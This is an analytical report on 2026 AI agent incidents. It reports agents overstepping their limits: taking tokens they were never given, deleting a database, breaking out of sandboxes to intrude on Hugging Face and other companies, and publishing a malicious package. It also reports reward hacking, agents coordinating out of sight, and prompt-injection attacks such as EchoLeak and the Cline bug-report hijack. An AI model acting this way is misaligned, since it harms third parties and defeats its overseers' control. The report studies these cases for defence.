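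An experiment that kept permissions constant found large differences between models. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools. All six could do the task, but three had far more power than it required. For a question about the user's calendar, for example, one tool might read only the calendar while another opened the whole workspace, including email and files. The researchers made the weaker tools fail with temporary problems such as connection errors, and counted how often a model used a powerful tool before trying all the weaker ones.

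Qwen3-8B did so in 65% of tasks. Six of the eleven models exceeded 30%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Every model had the same tools and permissions, so access can't explain the differences.

Failures made the models more likely to use powerful tools. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. The PocketOS agent also turned to a more powerful option after a failure. The test is a little harsh, though, because a model that has seen two connection errors has no evidence that the third weak tool would work, and it was allowed to use all the powerful tools.

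Telling models which tools are powerful only partly helps. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that such labels reduced needless use of powerful tools in every model with a measurable problem, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. But the labels often only delayed the switch to a more powerful tool, especially after a tool had failed.

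Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, reports mixed results. In more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some of which involved the risk of deleting data volumes, the model was more consistently cautious than its predecessor. But when it operated a computer through the screen and the task was impossible, it more often invented workarounds without asking. In one test, it was supposed to label an issue in a code repository that did not exist, so it created both. It kept inventing workarounds even when the system message discouraged it.

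The same tests sometimes included credentials that the model could take to get past a login, and Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than its predecessor to do so. Still, The American Bazaar reports that the model found and used other users' access tokens during testing, including one for GitHub and one for Slack. The model was therefore known to search for other people's tokens, although the test results can't show how often it does this in ordinary work.

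The user error argument fits Kiro better than PocketOS. Kiro apparently used permissions that its operator had, and the dispute is about whether the operator should have had them. At PocketOS, nobody gave the agent a Railway token for its task. The agent searched for one, took it from an unrelated file and used it for a purpose the token's owner had never intended. An ordinary deployment script with the same disk access would not have done this, because it uses only the credentials its author wrote into it. Even Abdelwahab, who blames the token's scope, writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it decided to do so while fixing something unrelated.

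A defender of the argument can reply that the agent could read the file, so the token was in effect part of its access. It is a sound rule that administrators should assume an agent holds every credential it can read, but following it is much harder than configuring a role correctly. Crane would have had to find every token on the machine and learn its true scope, when he did not know the scope of one he had made himself. The rule also doesn't explain why either agent chose deletion. The Kiro engineers wanted a problem solved, and the PocketOS agent had to deal with a mismatched credential. Either agent could have stopped and asked.

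The companies involved also have reasons to prefer their own explanations. Amazon sells Kiro, and Railway wants customers to trust its hosting. Crane, who had contacted lawyers, blamed Cursor and Railway more than his own storage of the token. When the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware knew of no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

### A lost television season

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. According to Digital Trends, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the season.

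TV4's explanation changed during the day. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, later said that no agent had acted on its own. By mid-afternoon, TV4 said its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Utley's (2026) *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI* also reports this last statement.

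"Human factor" could mean that an employee deleted the wrong folder, or that an employee gave an agent too much access, similar to what Amazon meant by "user error". The words "not AI" suggest the first, but they come from a party with an interest in the matter, and Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous. Without a log showing which program or person issued the command, the case is not evidence that an agent deleted anything.

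No one disputes that the backup failed, and according to The Insider, Lindqvist called that the main problem. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the season again, but one of Aftonbladet's sources put the loss at several hundred days of work.

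## Agents that reached systems they were never given

The PocketOS agent misused an access token, but the token and the database belonged to the company it was working for. In several cases in 2026, agents entered the systems of organisations that had no part in the task. Most of these agents were taking security tests run by their own developers, with the usual safeguards switched off, so the findings can't be applied directly to everyday use.

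### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed a security incident. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the intruders.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report give the company's account. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that Willison (2026) describes as 898 tasks based on real flaws in popular software. In each task, the agent has to turn a reported flaw into a working attack and prove that it worked by retrieving a secret string, called the flag, from the target.

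OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the safeguards that block hacking in its products and relied on sandboxes to contain the agents. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet, where they found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed.

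Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data, some of which they copied into public datasets. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud services and internal messaging. On 19 July, agents took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and an alert that day finally led OpenAI to discover the rest of the agents' activity.

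Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

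### Cheating that gained nothing

OpenAI attributes the incident to reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. When a shortcut produces the right result, training reinforces the shortcut. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent in training had to publish a post with a specified time on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the post's time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time. OpenAI found that this kind of probing had earned rewards and had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

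In ExploitGym, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task without carrying out the attack. But they had read the published paper on the test and inferred that a grader would check whether they had used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that they were looking for solutions, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the intrusion as an attempt to cover up the cheating.

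If the agents had only been looking for answers, OpenAI could have removed their reason to search by keeping the answers out of reach. But an agent trying to find out how someone will judge its work has a reason to search any system that might contain a clue. The search was also pointless here, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

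The agents began communicating without authorisation by leaving notes in the package service, which became a message board. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents with a dedicated tool, and believes the habit carried over to settings without the tool. On the board, agents specialised and assigned one another work. One agent, in the reasoning it wrote before acting, objected to doing unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

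Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, even though agents recognised in their reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

OpenAI set the scope of this inquiry and could redact non-public information, though it did not pay the investigators. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out. Their conclusions about motive depend more on its analysis than their counts of agents and messages do.

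### Tasks with no way out

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. If each discussed task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Even if the agents had discussed all 198 unsolved tasks, the 93% figure would leave room for only about 15 of the others.

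Running time explains part of this, because an agent stops once it solves its task but may keep running for days if it can't. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. Some of the 198 tasks may also have been very hard rather than impossible, but many tasks in the test had no proper solution. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw.

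On an impossible task, every legitimate approach fails. If the agent continues, the approaches it has left are increasingly improper ones. Even an agent that rarely crosses a line becomes a risk when it runs for long enough. Suppose that at each step it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying something forbidden, regardless of what it did before. The chance that it does so at least once in n steps is:

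1 − 0.999ⁿ

If an agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of reaching a system it was never given, the chance of it doing so at least once would be about 2% over 20 steps and 86% over 2,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but some agents in the 2026 incidents took about 2,000 actions.

An agent could stop instead of reaching a system it was never given, but training may give it no reason to. Suppose that passing a task earns a reward of R, while failing it or honestly reporting that it is impossible earns nothing. A forbidden approach with a chance q of passing then has an expected reward of q × R, which is more than the reward for stopping as long as q is above zero. In *What Happened*, Zvi Mowshowitz counts it among OpenAI's basic failures that its models could earn no reward by pointing out that a task was broken. OpenAI says it is now expanding its use of graders that reward a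 model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

After the target machine shut down on schedule in one of Anthropic's security tests, an internal research model went looking for it on the open internet. Anthropic later replayed the session with an added instruction that allowed the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns in every replay that started when the target disappeared, but within ten turns in only 40% of replays that started later, when it was already examining the internet.

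In another test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised the problem and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working. The agent tried to give up seven more times during the session, and between attempts it broke into an outside party's machine.

Anthropic already had training tasks meant to teach models to stop, in which the goal was impossible and models were rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the training for the final version of Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. That version was also trained not to ask unnecessary questions, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now says that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

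### Four tests connected to the internet

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it reported on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed some runs and that these contained a fourth incident.

All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompt asked the model to break into a fictional organisation's machine and find a flag. It told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The prompt did not specify which systems were off limits. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not need to get past a barrier to reach the internet.

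| Model | What it reached | What it did there | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | PyPI, the public store of Python software, and then a security company's live database | Published a malicious package that 15 outside machines installed | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
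| Internal research model | An unrelated company's system | Downloaded files and installed a remote-control script | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | A third party's machine | Took credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information | It used up its tokens |

Anthropic believes that all 15 machines that installed the package belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages in isolation to check them. One machine leaked credentials, which the model used to enter its owner's database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. The intrusions into the other companies were less obvious. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

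### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, arguably with good reason, because they had received false information about their surroundings. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped by itself.

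In September Anthropic withdrew much of this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said they believed. It now faults the models for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and for recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

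Claude Mythos 5 is the clearest example of biased reasoning. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation and treated later signs that the internet was real as part of the exercise. For example, when security scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted actors.

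The researchers showed each tool result from the run to fresh copies of the model, without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Not all of this difference is bias, because only the original model was instructed that it had no internet access. A model that trusts its operator should give that instruction some weight.

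A second experiment gives stronger evidence that Mythos 5 did not act out of a sincere belief that it was in a simulation. Researchers used a method called resampling, in which they cut the record of a session just before the model committed itself to publishing the package, edited what it had received and let it continue many times. When they added signs that the system was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, whether the added evidence pointed to a real system, a fake one or neither. In one replay it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless". If belief in the simulation had been the reason for its actions, weakening that belief should have changed them.

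Telling the model unambiguously that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminding it to stay within the systems named in the task also worked, but the effect faded quickly. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had received, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The researchers suspect that the model tended to carry on with what it was already doing, much as the trading agents in the goal drift experiments continued the behaviour in their history.

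Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. In the replays, adding evidence that the company was an established business only lowered the rate at which the model acted against it from about 69% to 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. When the researchers asked the model whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they then asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had.

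Clear limits in the prompt would probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but Mythos 5 might have needed those limits repeated at the right moment.

The internal research model's decision to stop was poor evidence of good judgement. When the researchers replayed the session from the point where it recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of replays, so Anthropic had originally observed one of the rarer outcomes. The model might still have stopped later in the other replays, since a small chance at each turn adds up if the decisions are independent, but Anthropic does not know whether they are.

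Nearly all of this analysis comes from Anthropic, whose models were at fault, though it published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine. Anthropic has also commissioned METR to investigate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says the investigation will initially last eight weeks, with broad access to staff and transcripts. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave METR's researchers access to its internal systems in October. METR does not appear to have published findings on these incidents yet.

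### Newer models in the same position

To see whether the behaviour persists, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test in which the only solution lies outside the permitted area. Another model runs the simulation and tries to provoke misconduct. In 82% of 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

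Anthropic presents this as an improvement, and it is one over Mythos 5. But three older models, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, scored between 21% and 27%. It seems more likely that Mythos 5 did exceptionally badly on this test than that the models have steadily improved.

The percentages are also hard to apply to real situations. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only when they had written that the environment was simulated, and in this test they were right, so they harmed nobody. However, Mythos 5 had given the same reason for attacking a real company. A model that acts less cautiously whenever it concludes that its environment is simulated is safe only if that conclusion is reliable.

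Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to hack rewards did so in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's view that reward hacking in training contributed to the real attack, although one specially trained model can't show how much it contributed.

### How far this applies to ordinary use

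These tests differed from everyday use. The developers had instructed the models to attack something and had turned off safeguards that their products include. Some of OpenAI's agents also had much larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and the influence of other agents.

In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the harness and system message from OpenAI's products. OpenAI does not give the starting rate, but if half of all agents misbehaved under the plain test prompt, a company running 10,000 agents would still have 50 that misbehaved after a hundredfold reduction.

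Anthropic likewise thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to conduct a cyberattack. It also says that its product safeguards would have provided further protection, although Mythos 5's claims about a simulation would have misled one of Anthropic's internal monitors.

But an agent can start probing for a way out even when its task is not offensive. In the earliest episode that OpenAI recounts in detail, on 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to break through the package service to reach the files, and failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. That note was the first message on what became the message board.

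Users often give agents tasks with the same kind of defect, such as a dead link or a document behind a login page. The two episodes show that an agent can behave this way without being assigned to hack anything. A customer's agent might behave differently, because these two were still in training and lacked the protections of a finished product.

Anthropic found a similar pattern when it gave models simulated jobs in software engineering, data engineering and system administration that they could not finish without probing or breaking the sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get past the boundary in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These rates are much higher than they would be in normal work, because every job was impossible within the rules. The fall to zero is encouraging and clearer than the improvement in the hacking test.

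OpenAI's agents entered other outside platforms besides Hugging Face. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, they hijacked a German-language wiki and a number of other sites, which OpenAI did not disclose until Reuters reported it.

The Australian gym booking is closer to ordinary use because it began with a private user's everyday errand. That agent got through a gap in the booking software, and Anthropic's models also got into real companies' systems through basic weaknesses. The permissions a user gives an agent with internet access therefore don't fully describe what it can reach, because it may also be able to enter any poorly protected system.

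## Hostile instructions and leaks of private data

Outsiders can also use an agent to get into its owner's systems without a password. If the agent reads something they wrote, such as an email, a web page or a bug report, it may follow instructions in the text. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls this technique, prompt injection, "a fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all large language models.

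### Instructions and data in one stream

The harness usually marks where the system message, the user's request and an opened email begin, but the model receives everything, including the marks, as a single sequence of tokens. Training teaches the model to give some parts more weight than others, but no software rule prevents it from acting on a sentence in an email as if the user had typed it. Hostile text can also make a compaction summary omit one of the user's rules, as Chen's experiments showed.

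*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces the problem to the same feature that makes models useful, their ability to follow instructions in ordinary language. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name. Programmers can stop many such attacks by checking that an entry has the expected format. But *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that ordinary language has no fixed format to check.

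People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its developer has forbidden. Jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the developer, while prompt injection harms the user. Willison warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss the danger of prompt injection.

### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write to a system folder, because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held Tymshare's billing records. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging notes, the compiler overwrote the records, even though the customer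 had no permission to change them.

The compiler could act on its own permission or the customer's, but it had no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A customer who wanted the compiler to write to the billing file would have needed a capability for that file.

An inbox agent is in a similar position because it has the right to read the mailbox, while a stranger who writes to the user does not. Capabilities solve only part of the problem. The compiler could identify which file name the customer had supplied, but an agent can be wrong about whose request it is carrying out. If the user has given it the capability to send mail, a hostile email may still get the agent to use it. The harness can prevent this by withholding that capability during tasks that don't need it,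 such as summarising the day's messages.

### Three conditions and the Rule of Two

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Users often create this combination by connecting tools from different suppliers, each of which can secure only its own tool. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. An email tool, for example, gives access to private messages, brings in text from strangers and can send replies.

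Meta turned this idea into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised by a person or through some other reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes making changes as well as sending messages. For example, an agent that can't send anything out could still delete a mailbox on a stranger's instructions.

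An agent can sometimes have all three properties at different times. In Meta's example, the agent first searches the internet without access to internal systems. It then gains that access but permanently loses the ability to communicate. Any hostile text from the search is still in its context, but the agent cannot send out what it reads afterwards.

### An email assistant with one condition removed

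Suppose an assistant reads all incoming mail, can search old messages and answers routine emails by itself. A stranger sends an email with hidden text instructing it to find the user's password reset emails and forward them. This could work because the assistant reads text from strangers, has access to private messages and can send email.

The developer could remove the untrusted content, including the hostile email, by letting the assistant read only mail from people the user trusts. But the assistant would then miss a new customer's first message, a delivery notice or a letter from a recruiter, and sorting unfamiliar mail is a large part of what people want from it. Some risk would also remain, since a friend may forward a hostile message or lose control of their account.

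Removing the private data makes the assistant even less useful. Without access to the mailbox, it can't summarise messages or look up what the user agreed to last month. Removing only the sensitive mail is more practical. The user could give the assistant a separate address for newsletters and public enquiries and keep password resets and personal mail elsewhere. The assistant could read and answer everything at that address, and a successful attack would expose only what was there.

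The third option is to let the assistant draft replies but have the user send them. The assistant can still read and search everything, so the user mainly loses the replies that would have gone out overnight. For most people this is probably the least disruptive of the three restrictions. It protects them only if they read the drafts and the developer blocks the other ways data can leak. Willison notes that an agent can leak data by loading an image from a website or by showing a link for the user to click. Under Meta's broader condition, deletions would need approval too. Even then, hidden text could make the assistant give a false summary.

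As Meta acknowledges, the Rule of Two does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. Meta describes it as a supplement to least privilege. In one of Meta's examples, the rule allows a coding agent to change production systems with little human involvement if it reads only trusted data. The PocketOS agent deleted a production database even though its context contained no known hostile text.

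### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security found that a single email could cause Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak a company's internal data. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail and documents. The sender didn't need an account at the company. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering an employee's later question, it could put confidential information into its reply in a form that the employee's software automatically sent to an outside server. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee didn't have to click anything and would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

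The leak was possible because Copilot could read every email and file the employee could, and combined strangers' mail with internal documents in one prompt. Copilot could not send email by itself, so someone reading a list of its tools would have thought it had no way to send data out. The researchers also got past Microsoft's filter for hostile instructions, its filter for outside links and its restriction on which websites the software could contact.

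Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published it, and said it knew of no attacks on customers.

In their title, Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first prompt injection exploit to take data from a commercial AI system without needing a click. This is easier to defend than their broader claim that EchoLeak was the first known case of attackers using prompt injection to take data from such a system. The broader claim is too strong because only researchers are known to have used EchoLeak, and Willison lists similar findings going back to 2023 in ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack.

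Researchers demonstrated a related leak, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have had no record of the leak.

### An attack through bug reports

An attack on Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, reached users. In December 2025, Cline set up a Claude agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and the agent could run shell commands while processing it. In Cline's own *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) calls this setup "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

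Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February. By then someone had used the flaw to steal credentials for publishing Cline's software. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) dates the theft to 27 January. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of Khan's public disclosure, then tried to cancel the exposed access token but deleted the wrong one.

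On 17 February, an unknown party used the remaining access token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. It was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to figures from the security firm StepSecurity in The Hacker News (2026).

OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no other changes. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the evidence fits a security researcher's demonstration better than a malicious campaign. However, an attacker could have used the same access token to deliver malware to the same people.

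The agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to bug reports, but not change the code. Those limits gave much less protection because the agent also had shell access, and its job shared temporary storage with the process that published new releases. Cline has since said that any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell.

Instructions can also come from a service that the developer trusts. In December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had returned error messages containing requests for AI agents to provide the computer's login name and public internet address, as well as the agent's task and operating instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company called this a measure against automated abuse and promised to stop sending such prompts. The developer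 did not provide the information, and there is no sign that any agent did. But developers applying the Rule of Two would probably have counted replies from their own cloud provider as trusted input.

### Agents of Chaos

Each of these cases exploits a specific flaw in one product. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when many people can talk to an agent over a longer period. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, an email account, stored memory and unrestricted shell access, and could use the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an openly available Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

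The agents followed most requests from people other than their owners, provided the requests didn't look harmful. The two Claude agents listed, created and transferred files for a researcher without involving their owner. A Kimi agent named Ash received an urgent request for a list of recent emails and returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to the requester. When asked for the contents, it also returned the text of nine unrelated emails.

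Another Kimi agent, Jarvis, managed a fictional owner's mailbox, where the researchers had planted private details. It refused a direct request for the social security number in an email. But when a researcher asked for the whole email, it sent the number along with bank and medical details. The agent evidently reacted more to the wording of the request than to what its answer would contain.

Ash could also mistake someone else for its owner. When a researcher took the owner's display name in a channel they had already used, Ash noticed that the researcher's account number had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. There it accepted the researcher as its owner, deleted its memory and configuration files on request, and reassigned administrative access.

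In a slower attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a set of community rules and save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added new rules. Ash followed them, removing people from the Discord server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked. The attack worked because text controlled by an outsider had become part of Ash's standing instructions.

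The agents resisted more obvious attacks. One refused to pass on instructions in encoded text, ignored instructions in an image, and dismissed messages formatted to look like system commands. Jarvis refused to change a bank account number in a stored email, although it was technically able to. These refusals suggest that the agents were better at recognising text that resembled a known attack than at judging whether an ordinary request came from someone entitled to make it.

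Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, not to measure how often they occur. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and the paper doesn't document every failed attempt. The most serious leaks came from agents running on Kimi, but the researchers did not try the same attacks on both models, so the study can't show which model is safer.

### Leaks without an attacker

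Some of the same agents revealed information that nobody was trying to extract. Ash promised to reply to a researcher by email only, then posted its reply in a public Discord channel, revealing that the researcher had told it a secret. It also published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of the Claude agents disclosed its owner's private email address while refusing to arrange a meeting with the owner. Shapira and colleagues attribute such leaks partly to the agents' failure to keep track of who could read which channel.

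In March 2026, an agent's advice led to a leak inside Meta. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. The advice was wrong. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* records that an employee reportedly followed it and that unauthorised staff could then access sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours.

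Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". That can be true if staff could have opened the data but nobody misused it. ITPro's headline, *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, reasonably emphasises the human's part, because a person reportedly made the change that exposed the data. Narrower data access for the agent would not have prevented this. If the agent had needed approval to post, the engineer could have caught the mistake, but only by recognising that the advice was wrong.

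Data can also leak from the company that runs the model. If an agent opens a file containing a password, the harness usually sends the password to the provider with the rest of the context. Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts containing fake credentials and unique web addresses to widely used AI services. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that third parties later visited addresses and used credentials from some of the prompts. Dragos found evidence of break-ins at providers and of unauthorised access by companies that resell the use of models. An agent's owner can't prevent either, but can keep real credentials out of the files the agent reads.

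### Training models to resist

Developers train their models to ignore instructions in untrusted text, and some models are much better at this than others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models as the models used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

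A rate of 0.5% is low for a single attempt, but an attacker can send the same email to many people. If the rate carried over to email assistants, a message to 10,000 users would succeed against 50 of them, or 850 at the higher rate. The number could be larger, because the competition's rates include failed experiments, while a real attacker can reuse attacks that have already worked. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. The number could also be smaller, because a commercial assistant may have additional filters that stop the message before it reaches the model.

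Both of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has run a recurring contest of this kind, with rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer products still have weaknesses. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents within ten days, including Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser.

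Willison objects to relying on resistance because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, and no one can be sure that a defence will work against all of them. Vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security. Shapira and colleagues likewise argue that prompt injection is a structural feature of these systems rather than a bug developers can fix. Still, the competition's best model let through about one-seventeenth as many attacks as its worst, so resistance is worth having even if it can't guarantee safety. It also barely limits what the user can do, while each restriction under the Rule of Two takes away something useful.

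### Separating trusted from untrusted text

Some proposed ways to separate outside text from instructions still depend on the model. Reddy and Gujral suggest labeling the start and end of outside text and instructing the model never to follow commands between the labels. This may help, but the labels are more text in the same prompt. Keeping outside mail out of the prompt is a firmer separation, though the model then can't use that mail in its answers. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly added an option to restrict Copilot's use of such mail.

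A developer can avoid some of this loss by dividing the work between two models. Suppose a user wants to send a price list to everyone who has asked for one. The first model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. The second reads each email but has no tools, and the harness accepts only "yes" or "no" from it. If the answer is "yes", ordinary software sends the fixed price list to the sender. A hostile email could cause a wrong answer, but at worst a stranger would receive a price list.

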